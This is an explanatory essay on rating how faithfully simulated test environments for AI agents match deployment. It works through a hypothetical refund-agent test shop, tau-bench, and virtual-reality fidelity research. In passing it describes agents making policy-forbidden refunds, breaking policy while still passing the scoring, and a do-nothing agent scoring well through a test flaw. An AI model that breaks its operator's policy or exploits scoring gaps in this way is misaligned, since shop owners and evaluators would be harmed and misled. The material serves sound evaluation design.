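# Rating how closely simulated test environments for AI agents match deployment conditions

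## What is being rated, and for which claim

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by observing an environment and acting on it, often through software tools. Its developers usually run it in a test environment before deployment, which is its use with real customers, files or money. A test environment is a simulated, emulated or isolated setting, such as a mock web shop, a network of virtual machines or a copy of an office's document store. Deployment conditions are the features of the real setting that can change what the agent does or what its actions cause. Fidelity is the degree to which a test environment matches a stated set of these conditions. A fidelity rating grades that match so that someone who was not present at the test can judge how far its results apply to real use.

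### A refund agent in a test shop

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer its customers by chat. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds without staff approval. Before the launch, the shop's engineers build a test shop. They copy the order database, change the names in it, and connect the agent's refund tool to the copy, so that a refund changes a record but moves no money. A second language model, called a simulated user, plays the customers. In each conversation it follows a short script that specifies who the customer is, what they bought and what they want. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced.

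The test for this imaginary shop is modelled on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which includes a retail test with 500 invented users, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change it makes to the database and its replies include both amounts. It works under a written policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). The policy requires it to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and to list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before making it. It may pass the customer to a human only when the request is beyond its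 own powers. Yao and colleagues say they took inspiration from real shops but designed the simplest database structure, tools and rules that would still make a workable test.

### Four meanings of realism

People who call the test shop realistic may mean any of four things. One is fidelity, or how closely the shop matches deployment conditions. A refund tool that returns the same error messages as the live tool increases fidelity, while a simulated customer who never loses patience reduces it.

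Reproducibility means that a second run under the same settings gives the same result, within the limits of chance. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that builders freeze the whole environment on release and avoid live websites. Freezing a simulated shop's stock, prices and policy makes a test easier to repeat but less like a live shop, where they change. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests in real settings, including one where Anthropic and Andon Labs had the AI model Claude run a small office shop with real customers, inventory and money. Because that test took place in the shop itself, its fidelity to that shop is not in question, but no one can repeat it under the same conditions.

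Containment means the barriers that keep an agent's actions in a test from affecting the real world. The test shop has good containment because its refund tool isn't connected to a payment service. But this also means the agent never encounters a payment service's refusals, delays and reversals, so the engineers gave up some fidelity for containment.

A rating can also address whether a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve a request that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct handling leaves the database unchanged, which an agent that does nothing always does. It would have scored the same on an exact replica of an airline's systems,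 because the fault lies in how the tasks and the scoring fit together.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for funding proposals, similarly lists high fidelity, external validity, safety and reproducibility as separate requirements. It uses "external validity" to mean a principled account of the deployment conditions under which conclusions from a simulation should and should not be trusted.

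Labels for the type of environment can also be mistaken for ratings of how closely it matches deployment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes simulated, mediated and physical environments. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects with no human in between, and its changes persist and may be irreversible. The distinction rests on how long changes last, whether anyone can undo them, and what they mean for others. The paper combines the type of environment with the agent's power inside it in a matrix that runs from E.0 to E.5. An agent with narrow powers in a physical environment is rated E.3, the same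 as an agent with comprehensive control of a simulated one. The matrix is meant as a rough guide to how much oversight an agent needs.

The grade does not depend on how faithfully a simulation copies the real environment. A toy shop with ten orders and a detailed replica of the live shop both count as simulated, and an agent with the same powers would get the same grade in each. The live shop itself is hard to classify, because a refund goes straight through payment software, with no employee in between and no physical object at the end. If a clerk had to approve every refund, the live shop would become a mediated environment and its stakes would fall. Whether the test shop was a good copy would then depend partly on whether it also included a clerk.

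### Why fidelity needs a claim

A test environment matches deployment in some respects and not others, and which respects matter depends on the claim being tested. In the test shop, for example, the refund tool responds immediately, while the live payment service sometimes takes half a minute and sometimes doesn't respond at all. This difference doesn't affect the claim that the agent applies the shop's 30-day return limit correctly, so the test shop is good enough for testing it. But the difference may be decisive for the claim that the agent never refunds an order twice, because an agent that gets no response may well try again, and this makes the test shop nearly useless for testing that claim.

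If environment A reproduces every condition that environment B reproduces, and does so at least as well, then A is at least as faithful as B for any claim. In practice, this is rarely the case. For example, one simulated shop might have paid human testers and an invented database, while another has customers played by a model and a true copy of the orders. Each is more faithful on some conditions, so an overall ranking requires weighting the conditions, and the weights depend on the claim.

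Simulation engineers have long judged models against their intended use, and *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Verification checks whether a program correctly implements its specified model, while validation checks whether the model represents the real system adequately for the intended use. What counts as adequate also depends on how serious a wrong decision would be. A coarse simulation may be enough for finding bugs, but a claim about deployment needs evidence for every channel the claim depends on.

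Singh and colleagues turn this into a fixed form for reporting a test. The report states that system U has property P over the scenarios the testers ran in sandbox S, under assumptions Λ, with interventions I and measurement procedure M, subject to a qualification Q about uncertainty and validity. These observations support a deployment claim D only as far as Λ justifies inferring D from them.

For the refund agent, U is the whole system that will go live, including the language model, its instructions and the code around its tools. S is the test shop with its barriers and logs. I covers the engineers' means of stopping a run, and M consists of comparing databases and reading the conversations. If the engineers ran 115 scripted requests eight times each, P might be that the agent never refunded an order that the policy excludes in any of the 920 runs. D is the claim the shop's manager wants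 to check, that the live agent will make a forbidden refund in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Part of the gap between P and D is arithmetic and belongs under Q. If the true rate of forbidden refunds is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 920, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.33%, so seeing no forbidden refunds is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of one in 300 conversations. Supporting the manager's figure would take about 3,000 independent runs without a forbidden refund, and eight runs of the same script are not independent. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of solving a task on all eight attempts.

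All of this would still apply if the test shop were a perfect copy. The rest of the step from P to D depends on Λ, for which Singh and colleagues name six kinds of assumption: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance.

### The six assumptions

Fidelity assumptions specify which channels between the agent and its world the test shop represents, such as the refund tool's replies, its errors and delays, and the customers' messages. A false one can be very hard to notice. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four faults in the researchers' own sandbox, none of which raised an error. A query in a syntax the sandbox did not recognise returned an empty list, as if nobody matched. The sandbox ignored misspelled field names, so a query containing one returned the entire database instead of a filtered part. Every portfolio reference produced the same plausible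 figures. The records stayed in the order the researchers had generated them, so a broadened query returned the fifty most compliant ones and the agent could not reach the out-of-scope records. This last fault suppressed the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure, and they found it only by searching for ways their instrument might be preventing the agent from misbehaving. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. In a test shop with the same faults, a refund agent would wrongly tell a customer that her order does not exist, and its logs would show no error.

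Coverage concerns which events and which attackers the scenarios include. τ-bench deliberately excludes customers who do not know what they want. Yao and colleagues rewrote each script until it allowed only one correct final state of the database, because their program could not otherwise have marked the result. Real customers will be vague and change their minds, and a few will lie. An agent that accepts a name and a postcode as proof of identity will also accept them from a former flatmate, and scenarios with only honest customers provide no evidence about what happens next. The opposite error is to include things that never occur. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), on agents that work in a command-line terminal, therefore gives every altered condition in its tests two scores: one for whether the condition could arise in practice, and one for how faithfully the test implements it.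 On a five-point scale, with a language model as rater, mean plausibility was between 3.74 and 3.81 across three task sets, and mean fidelity was between 4.35 and 4.51. Both sets of figures depend on how reliable the rater is, but the distinction is useful regardless, because a test can faithfully implement a situation that no customer will ever bring about.

Observability assumptions concern what the logs and checks miss. Yao and colleagues acknowledge such a gap in their scoring. The program checks the database after the conversation, so an agent can break the policy by issuing the correct return without first asking the customer, and still pass. The tool also changes the order's status to "return requested", but the test shop contains no information about whether any money reaches the customer. The gap can be large even when the effect is physical and visible. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li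 and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated smart-home scenarios on real installations. A simulator had passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures, each shorter than a second, that checks of the settled state had missed.

The containment assumption in the refund case is that the copied tool holds no credentials for the live payment service and that confirmation emails are never delivered. This protects the shop during the test, but it also affects the deployment claim. Singh and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone infers that an agent is safe on real accounts from its high scores in WebArena and ToolSandbox, test environments made of self-hosted websites and simulated tools. Such a test may log every step and be easy to repeat, but it provides no evidence that permission limits would restrain the agent on a real account. Under their framework, a claim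 can be no stronger than its weakest necessary support, so the inference is not supported at all. If the shop's manager relies on a limit of 200 euros per refund, the engineers have to test that limit with an agent that tries to exceed it.

A transfer assumption holds that the agent will behave in the live shop as it did in the engineers' scenarios, and measurements with real people can test it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 39.0% of conversations on tasks it had solved in three of five runs with a simulated customer, and in 30.8% on tasks it had failed in all five. Chance may explain part of the unexpected success on the hardest tasks, because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty and five failures in a row do not prove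 a success rate of zero. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop on the tasks that the agent had solved three times out of five. When the researchers changed only the language model playing the customer, the agent's success rate over all 115 tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues from these results that the match between simulation and deployment should be treated as a validity problem of its own, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers on all 165 retail and airline tasks.

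Governance assumptions specify who may review the preserved record and how it informs the decision to launch. They matter when the record is wrong. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, a summary table had omitted one of the scored boundaries, so a breach that occurred in seventeen of twenty runs appeared as zeros. A manager who saw only the summary would have had no reason to hesitate. Singh and colleagues also distinguish supervised procedure from technical validation. A signature on the test report makes someone accountable for the launch, but it is not evidence that the simulated customers resemble real ones.

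### Listing the deployment conditions

A rating of the environment mainly concerns the fidelity assumption, and the rater cannot start assessing it until the claim is written down. The claim must be specific enough that a reader can tell what would refute it, such as "In live conversations the agent refunds only orders that the policy allows, with fewer than one exception in a thousand." "The agent is safe to launch" is too vague.

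For each feature of the live shop, the rater then asks whether an agent could pass the test in a shop without that feature and still violate the claim in deployment. If so, the feature goes on the list. The typeface of the chat window is left off because the agent never receives it. The rater also asks whether any obstacle in the test could make an agent fail although it would manage in practice. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a capable agent can fail a benchmark task because of a rate limit or a brittle button, so they hold that benchmark scores can understate deployed capability as easily as overstate it.

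Finding the candidates takes the most work. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful checklist of what any report of an interactive test should specify: the initial states, the allowed actions, what the agent can observe, how its counterparts behave, the stopping rules, the randomness, what persists and what the testers reset. Persistence, for instance, is easy to forget. In deployment, a customer whose refund the agent refused on Monday may write again on Tuesday, but the test shop starts afresh after every conversation.

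The rater then marks each condition on the list as reproduced, simplified or left out. The list for the imaginary shop might begin as follows.

| Deployment condition | How its absence could defeat the claim | In the test shop |
|---|---|---|
| The refund policy in its current wording | The agent may apply a simple rule correctly and misread an exception | Reproduced |
| Order records with their real gaps and errors | A wrong delivery date can make an excluded order look eligible | Reproduced, as of the day of the copy |
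| Delays and lost replies from the payment service | An agent that gets no answer may refund the order again | Left out; the tool always answers at once |
| Vague, impatient or dishonest customers | Pressure or a false story may obtain a refund that a polite request would not | Simplified; a language model follows a script |
| Repeated contact about one order | The agent may grant on Tuesday what it refused on Monday | Left out; the shop resets after each conversation |

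These marks are not yet grades, because a "simplified" feature may have no effect on the claim or may invalidate it. The rater should at least note in which direction the simplification pushes the result. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. For a claim about forbidden refunds, this probably makes the agent look better than it should, since a polite customer is less likely to keep pushing until the agent gives in.

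A test can still be useful if the engineers left out a deployment condition. They can add the condition, since a refund tool that sometimes fails to respond isn't hard to build, or they can narrow the claim until it no longer depends on that condition. Singh and colleagues narrow the claim in each of their worked examples. For the web agents, they replace a claim about safety on real accounts with one about completing tasks under the authority that the sandboxed tools grant. The only thing they rule out is dropping a necessary item from the argument because its rating is inconvenient.

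### Declaring the match, and the cost of a closer one

Xuan and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should publish a declaration of this kind themselves, stating which deployment conditions the benchmark models faithfully, which it deliberately abstracts away, and which claims its fidelity can and cannot support. They argue for this because they think no single balance between realism and control is best in every case. A high-fidelity environment gives richer evidence about behaviour in its setting but is expensive, noisy and harder to control. A controlled simulator makes repetition and comparison easier, but an agent may do well in it by exploiting its quirks. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which compromise the makers chose.

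Part of the expense is running costs. An interactive test can require long runs, an environment that keeps its state, repeated trials, a person or model to play the counterpart, and the storage and judging of full records of behaviour. In an example from the high end of the range, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's real App Store. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and the other 97.5% on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A simulated review with instant answers would have cut the total to roughly $25, but it would also have removed part of what the researchers wanted to test, which was whether an agent could get an app through the whole process, including review.

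Noise may be the bigger problem. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that with so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. Such tests therefore show what an agent is able to do but cannot cleanly rank one agent above another. A shop choosing between two refund agents may learn more from a simplified simulation in which both handle the same customers a thousand times, if the simplifications do not favour one of them.

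A declaration covers only what its makers know. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* could in good faith have marked its database queries as reproduced until the audit proved otherwise. Even so, a wrong entry in a published list is easier to challenge than a missing one, because anyone who finds a query that the copy answers wrongly knows which entry it refutes and which claims depended on that entry. Xuan and colleagues want the cost and fidelity of a test to match its claim, rather than high fidelity everywhere. For the refund agent, that would mean spending money on lost replies and less obliging customers, and leaving out the product photographs.

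## Measuring sensory richness and interactivity

A list of the conditions that a test environment reproduces, simplifies or omits doesn't show how good each copy is. Virtual reality researchers have worked on finer scales since the early 1990s. In *Defining Virtual Reality*, Steuer (1992) proposed an early one that rates a medium by how richly it addresses the senses and how far its users can change what it presents. A test environment for an AI agent also presents information and accepts actions, so a rater could try to grade it on the same variables. This would extend the scheme, because Steuer wrote about people and the media they use.

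### Virtual reality as an experience

At the time, most definitions of virtual reality listed equipment: a computer, a head-mounted display and a pair of wired gloves. Steuer, a communication researcher at Stanford, objected that such a list only sorts systems by whether they have the equipment. It provides no way to compare two systems that both have the equipment, or to identify what they have in common with a system that lacks it. It also leaves researchers without a clear object of study, since hardware by itself is not "a virtual reality".

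Steuer started instead from presence, the sense of being in an environment. Telepresence is that sense when a medium produces it, and it is stronger the more a person feels present in the mediated environment rather than in their physical surroundings. He defined a virtual reality as any environment, real or simulated, in which someone experiences telepresence. He acknowledged that this covers nearly all mediated experience. A telephone call qualifies because both speakers seem to meet somewhere other than either one's room. So does the work of nuclear plant operators who watch the inside of a reactor through a movable camera and handle radioactive chemicals with remote mechanical hands. Such a wide definition lets researchers rate a letter, a telephone and a headset on the same scales.

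The two scales, vividness and interactivity, describe the technology rather than the person using it. Two people wearing the same headset therefore use an equally vivid medium, though one may feel far more present than the other.

### Breadth and depth

Vividness is how richly an environment presents information to the senses. Steuer divides it into breadth, the number of senses a medium engages at once, and depth, the resolution within each sense.

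Steuer's most striking example of breadth is the Sensorama, an arcade machine that Mort Heilig built to simulate a motorcycle ride through Manhattan. The rider sees the streets, hears the engine, smells exhaust and pizza, and feels the handlebars vibrate. Steuer attributes the effect to redundancy across the senses. Drops of water on the skin could come from a sprinkler, and the smell of a wet dog could have many causes. But if a person also sees rain on the street and hears tyres on wet pavement, there are few explanations other than rain.

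He illustrates depth by comparing the telephone with the compact disc. Both address only hearing, so they have the same breadth. But a telephone line carries just enough sound quality to make speech comprehensible, while a disc has to carry the much wider range of frequencies in recorded music. The telephone is less vivid but fully adequate for its purpose.

Steuer thought it likely that breadth and depth multiply in producing a sense of presence, each enhancing the other. He gave no formula, but a simple version is P = kBD, where P is presence, B is breadth, D is depth and k is a constant. Adding a sense then raises P by kD, so a second sense adds more presence in a high-resolution medium than in a low-resolution one. Under an additive rule, P = aB + cD, it would add the same amount, a, in either. Steuer left the question to later research. An experiment could distinguish the two rules by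 varying breadth and depth separately and checking whether the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

### Speed, range and mapping

Interactivity is the extent to which users can modify the form and content of a mediated environment in real time. Speed is how quickly the environment takes in a user's input. A telephone transmits a remark immediately, while an answering machine stores it for an unknown time.

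Range is how much a user can change. Steuer illustrates range with a series of video systems. A television viewer can only turn a broadcast on or off, but someone watching a videotape can pause it and skip parts. An interactive laserdisc lets the viewer jump to any point in a few seconds, and a computer animation can let them act on individual objects in the scene.

Mapping is how naturally and predictably a user's actions connect to their effects. Turning a steering wheel to steer an on-screen car is a natural mapping, while wiggling the left toe to raise the volume would be an arbitrary one. The layout of a typewriter keyboard is also arbitrary, but people only have to learn it once because it is standard.

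A book is not interactive under Steuer's definition, even if the reader jumps from chapter to chapter, because the book stays the same. Steuer acknowledges this limitation. He also notes that his single dimension combines two variables that Thomas Sheridan, who studied remotely operated machines, had kept apart: control over one's sensors and the ability to modify the environment. It is worth separating them again for AI agents, because an agent that can open every order record but change none of them has a lot of control over what it observes, yet can't issue a wrong refund. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly put the power of an observation-only agent close to zero, because it cannot modify its environment.

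### Richness is not resemblance

In a footnote, Steuer explains that he deliberately left resemblance to real objects out of his definition of vividness, because there is no way to decide whether a unicorn in virtual reality looks like a real one. This is sensible in a theory of media, which has to cover cartoons and fantasy worlds, but it means that a high vividness grade is not evidence that a simulation matches anything.

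Suppose the live shop's customers send in small, blurred photographs of damaged goods, while the test shop supplies large, sharp ones. The test shop has greater depth but lower fidelity. An agent that spots a cracked lid in a sharp photograph may miss it in a blurred one, so the more vivid test can overstate how well the agent will do in the live shop.

The same problem affects interactivity. The test shop's instant refund tool would earn a higher grade for speed than the slower live payment service, although this difference could conceal duplicate refunds. A test tool that let the agent edit any field of any order would likewise have more range than the live tool but match it less closely. Mapping is a partial exception. Steuer holds that where an action has a direct real-world counterpart, such as throwing a ball, the control should match the natural action as closely as possible, but this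 compares the control with human movement.

A rater could partly fix this by grading the test and live environments on the same variables and recording the differences. If the test tool scores 5 for speed and the live tool scores 2, they don't match on speed. But equal scores would not prove a match, because two photographs with the same resolution can show different goods.

### An outcome that only people can report

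Steuer meant vividness and interactivity to explain telepresence, which is a human experience. He expected both to increase it, but he thought their relative importance would vary with the person and the content. He also foresaw a possible exception, in which rapid stimulation of several senses takes up so much attention that little is left for deliberate interaction.

Telepresence is the wrong outcome for rating an agent's test environment, because a deployment claim is about what the agent does. Dropping telepresence and keeping the five technical variables would leave no basis in the scheme for weighing them against each other. A rater couldn't tell, for example, whether one more point for depth makes up for one point less for speed. Having the agent fill in a presence questionnaire wouldn't help, because researchers developed these questionnaires for people, and no one could say what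 a language model's answers measured.

### Naming the thing to be matched

Later researchers returned to resemblance but required a stated object of comparison. In *The Interaction Fidelity Model*, Bonfert, Steinicke and colleagues (2024) define interaction fidelity as how exactly a system reproduces a reference interaction. The reference can be a real-world activity, in which case fidelity is the same as realism, or it can be an earlier system or a work of fiction. The swords in the game *Beat Saber* are unrealistic but closely match the lightsabers of *Star Wars*. Even a unicorn, which has no real counterpart, can be rated if the designer names the story or picture it is meant to match. Changing the reference changes the fidelity grade, even if the system stays the same.

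The model represents an interaction as a loop from the user's body through the computer and back to the user's mind, with one component of fidelity for each stage.

| Component | What it covers | Example of a low and a high level |
|---|---|---|
| Action | How closely the user's behaviour matches the reference | Pressing a button to pick something up; closing the fingers around it |
| Detection | How exactly the input devices register that behaviour | Registering that a frightened player jumps; also registering sweat and muscle tension |
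| Transfer | How well the system turns measurements into virtual actions | Jittery, anatomically absurd fingers; smooth and plausible ones |
| Simulation | How closely the virtual world and its reactions match the reference | A tennis opponent that only reacts to the ball; one with goals and conversation |
| Rendering | How closely the generated output matches what the user should receive | One looped footstep; steps that fit the floor and the walker's movements |
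| Display | How exactly the devices produce the physical stimuli | A saw that only vibrates; one with weight and resistance |
| Perceptual | How closely the user's perception matches the reference | Coarse touch signals on the sensitive hand; the same signals on the less sensitive back |
| Experiential | How closely the whole experience matches the reference | Virtual humans that seem uncanny; a bow that feels drawn although the controller only vibrates |

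Action, perceptual and experiential fidelity depend on the user, and the other five depend on the system. Bonfert and colleagues split simulation fidelity further so that it doesn't become a "black box". Presentational fidelity concerns the properties of objects, such as the shape and surface of an apple. Behavioural fidelity concerns virtual people and other agents, including what they can perceive, how they decide and which actions they can perform. Physical fidelity concerns the laws of motion, and it is low if a stone that should skip across a lake sinks. Scenario fidelity concerns how things fit together, such as whether chairs stand under the table and whether the switch turns on the light.

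Of these four, behavioural fidelity is the easiest to apply to the refund agent. If a simulated customer is more polite than real customers, the fault is in its behaviour, and better rendering or display would not correct it. Scenario fidelity also applies if it is taken to cover records, such as whether a refund changes the customer's balance. Physics is much harder to apply because it has no clear equivalent in an order database.

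Bonfert and colleagues apply the model to LapSim, a commercial simulator for keyhole surgery, with real surgery as the reference. LapSim's grips measure the movement of the instruments very precisely, but it doesn't capture the trainee's voice or posture. Tissue responds accurately to cutting, but when the trainee damages a blood vessel, blood spills out and doesn't flow anywhere, and the virtual staff move sluggishly. Bonfert and colleagues therefore rate simulation fidelity as high in some respects and low in others. An average would hide the unrealistic bleeding from a surgeon who wants to practise controlling a haemorrhage.

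Fidelity in this model describes how closely a simulation matches the real thing, not how good the simulation is. A second example is a game that teaches juggling and deliberately departs from real juggling because the departures help people learn. This distinction helps raters because they need to establish how close the match is before asking how close it needs to be.

The model has no units and no rule for combining the components, and Bonfert and colleagues call their own example ratings subjective and contestable. They validated the model through interviews with 14 virtual reality experts. Experts can judge whether the components are clear and complete, but their approval isn't evidence that a system with higher grades predicts real behaviour better.

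### Better displays, better controls and worse aim

Many studies compared a headset or projection room with a desktop computer, which changes both the display and the controls. McMahan, Bowman and colleagues varied the two separately in *Evaluating Display Fidelity and Interaction Fidelity in a Virtual Reality Game* (2012). Their 24 participants, 23 of them male, played a shooting game inside a three-metre-wide cube with projections on all six sides.

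Participants saw stereoscopic images all around them in the high-fidelity display condition and flat images on one wall in the low-fidelity condition. The researchers kept the resolution and frame rate the same. With the high-fidelity controls, participants aimed a handheld wand and moved through the game by stepping away from the centre of the cube, and they moved faster the further they stepped. With the low-fidelity controls, they used a mouse and keyboard. Each participant played all four combinations of display and controls, and the researchers balanced the order. Each combination had ten map sections, with eight androids to shoot in each section.

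Neither the display nor the controls had a significant effect on completion time when averaged over the levels of the other, but the combination had a large effect. Participants were faster when both were high or both were low than in either mixed condition. They took the least damage when both were high, and the most when they had the surrounding display with a mouse and keyboard. But they hit more often with the simpler display (48.2% against 45.1%) and with the simpler controls (49.6% against 43.7%).

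Although accuracy fell, participants reported a stronger sense of presence. The mean score on a standard presence questionnaire was 2.75 with the surrounding display and 1.33 with the single wall. It was 3.00 with the natural controls and 1.08 with the mouse and keyboard. Participants also rated the combination of surrounding display and natural controls as the most engaging and the most usable.

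McMahan and colleagues attribute the good performance at the two extremes to familiarity, because one resembled a desktop game and the other resembled acting in the real world, while the mixed conditions resembled nothing participants knew. Strategy also changed with the display. Most players sprayed bullets while swinging the crosshair towards an enemy when they used the surrounding display, but usually aimed before firing when they used the single wall.

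Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but awkward controls may also have hurt results in the mixed conditions. To combine a mouse with six screens, the researchers had to let the crosshair travel all the way around the cube, and players stood at a turntable to follow it. The experiment also had no real-world comparison, so it can't show which condition best predicts how people would act outside a game. If the reference is an ordinary desktop shooter, the most faithful of the four conditions is the one with the poorest display and simplest controls.

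The effect of a better display depended on the controls, which is the important result for anyone rating test environments. If an engineer improves only one part of a simulation, its results may move further from those of the real setting, even though the sum of its grades would rise.

### A presence scale with separate scores

Ordinary presence questionnaires give little help in identifying which part of a system led to a high or low score. Belga, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to build one that does this in *The Fidelity-based Presence Scale (FPS)*. They distinguish interaction fidelity, display fidelity and scenario fidelity, which includes gravity and how objects behave.

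They began with 68 questions from five well-known questionnaires and asked 16 presence researchers to rate the importance of each on a nine-point scale. They originally planned to keep a question only if at least 70% of the experts rated it 7 or higher. Since this would have left six questions, they lowered the required rating to 6 for the first round, which left 32. In the second round, 14 of the experts rated the reworded questions, and 11 met the original threshold.

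They then tested these 11 questions with 55 people, who put away virtual dishes in a kitchen under eight conditions. Participants either grabbed the dishes with virtual hands or moved them from a distance with a pointing ray. Gravity always worked in half the conditions, while in the other half each released dish had a 50% chance of floating. The kitchen had either realistic textures and sound, or plain surfaces and silence. After a statistical analysis of the 440 completed questionnaires, the researchers dropped one more question, about awareness of events in the real world, and grouped the remaining ten under three scores.

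On the seven-point scale, the interaction score was 5.28 with virtual hands and 4.20 with the ray. The scenario score was 5.04 with reliable gravity and 4.78 without it, and the display score was 4.58 with the realistic kitchen and 4.37 with the plain one. Only the first difference is large. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for the other two, but its F statistics of 8.66 and 6.87, with 1 and 54 degrees of freedom, correspond to about 0.005 and 0.01. Both differences are still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for them is weaker than reported.

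The three scores also share questions. Two count towards all three, and every question in the scenario score also counts towards the display score. A system that raises one score will therefore tend to raise the others, so it is difficult to trace a change to one component outside an experiment like this. Belga and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task in one setting and that the scale needs further study.

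In Belga and colleagues' experiment, the parts again depended on each other. Realistic graphics and sound raised the total presence score significantly when participants had virtual hands, but not when they had the ray. This resembles Steuer's conjecture that breadth and depth multiply, but it concerns a different pair of variables. Neither experiment separates breadth from depth, because McMahan and colleagues varied only what participants saw, and Belga and colleagues changed textures and sound together. The two experiments give a reason to expect such dependencies, but they do not test Steuer's conjecture.

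### Performance instead of illusion

A more basic objection is that presence may be the wrong thing to measure even for people. In *On the nature and evaluation of fidelity in virtual environments*, Stoffregen, Bardy and colleagues (2003) argue that, with rare exceptions, a simulator cannot provide stimulation identical to that of the system it simulates. A flight simulator on a movable base, for example, can tilt and shake its pilot but cannot keep accelerating across a continent. Users can detect from such differences that they are in a simulator, and those who do are perceiving their situation correctly.

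If so, a measure that assumes users are under an illusion has little practical value, and it may do harm by leading developers to focus on features unrelated to fidelity. Stoffregen and colleagues suggest that measuring performance would be more useful in many applications. On this view, a flight simulator is faithful to the extent that pilots perform in it as they do in the aircraft, whether or not they forget they are in a simulator.

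Their analysis focuses on simulators that move the user, though they think it may apply more widely. Its premise is weaker for a software agent, because a single reply from a copied refund tool can match the live tool's reply character for character, even if a long series of replies is harder to get right. The preference for performance carries over more easily, because it doesn't require the agent to have experiences and, like a deployment claim, it concerns what the agent does.

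### A grocery shop and an order system

Comparing two test environments shows how the five variables apply to agents. *Sari Sandbox* (Gajo, Merales and colleagues, 2025) describes its three-dimensional convenience store as high-fidelity and photorealistic. The store is built for embodied agents, which move a body through a space, and it has three layouts, 250 grocery products, refrigerators and a self-checkout counter. People can enter it with a headset, and an agent controls the same kind of avatar through a programming interface. The other environment is the imaginary refund shop's text-only order system, which has three operations: look up an order, issue a refund and reply to the customer.

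The grades below are illustrative and do not come from any of the works discussed. They run from 1 (very little) to 5 (about as much as direct experience of a real place offers).

| Variable | Sari Sandbox, person with a headset | Sari Sandbox, agent | Text-only order system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Range | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mapping | 4 | 2 | 2 |

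The headset provides sight and a little touch, since the controllers vibrate when a hand hovers over an object the user can pick up. The agent receives screenshots and figures for its position and grip, so the same shop has less breadth for the agent than for a person. Depth is high for both. When Gajo and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the product labels, it found 94.3% of the text, and 98.6% of the text it reported was correct. It did worse on rotated text and decorative lettering.

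The shop loses points for speed because it averaged 23 to 35 frames per second, depending on the layout, and its designers wanted 60. The agent was also slow, averaging 7 to 13 minutes on easy tasks that people completed in about a minute, partly because its language model needed time to generate text. The agent's slowness doesn't lower the grade, because speed in Steuer's sense is a property of the environment. The order system responds at once and gets a 5.

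Range is high because users can grab, turn, place and throw products, open cabinets and operate the checkout. Mapping depends on whether a person or the agent is acting. A person picks up a cereal box by reaching for it, while the agent has to send commands with three-dimensional coordinates. That would be unnatural for a person, but it isn't clear what a natural control would be for a language model, so the 2 in the agent's column is little more than a guess. The same applies to the order system's commands.

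Multiplying breadth by depth would give vividness scores of 8, 4 and 1, but these products have no definite meaning because the grades only express an order. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

The grades also don't show which environment is the better test. In a test of whether a chat agent makes forbidden refunds, the order system can closely match deployment with nearly the lowest possible vividness, because the deployed agent also works through text and tools. Sari Sandbox is much richer but contains no refund requests.

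Sari Sandbox is relevant to a claim that a robot can fetch and scan groceries, but the grades still leave out information a rater needs. The smallest print on a bag of crisps is meant to be legible, yet the shop treats the bag as a rigid object, so no agent can crush it. To scan an item, the checkout tests whether an invisible surface in front of the barcode faces the scanner the right way. It doesn't read the printed barcode, so a creased or smudged one never causes a failure. Gajo and colleagues also included only food whose packaging they could flatten and scan. This produced sharp labels but left out loose fruit and vegetables, making the stock less like that of a shop that sells fresh produce.

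Some of their work does support a match with real shops. They surveyed convenience stores before choosing the products and layouts, and grouped similar goods on the shelves as real shops do. Steuer's variables don't capture this information, although it is better evidence of fidelity than the sharpness of the labels.

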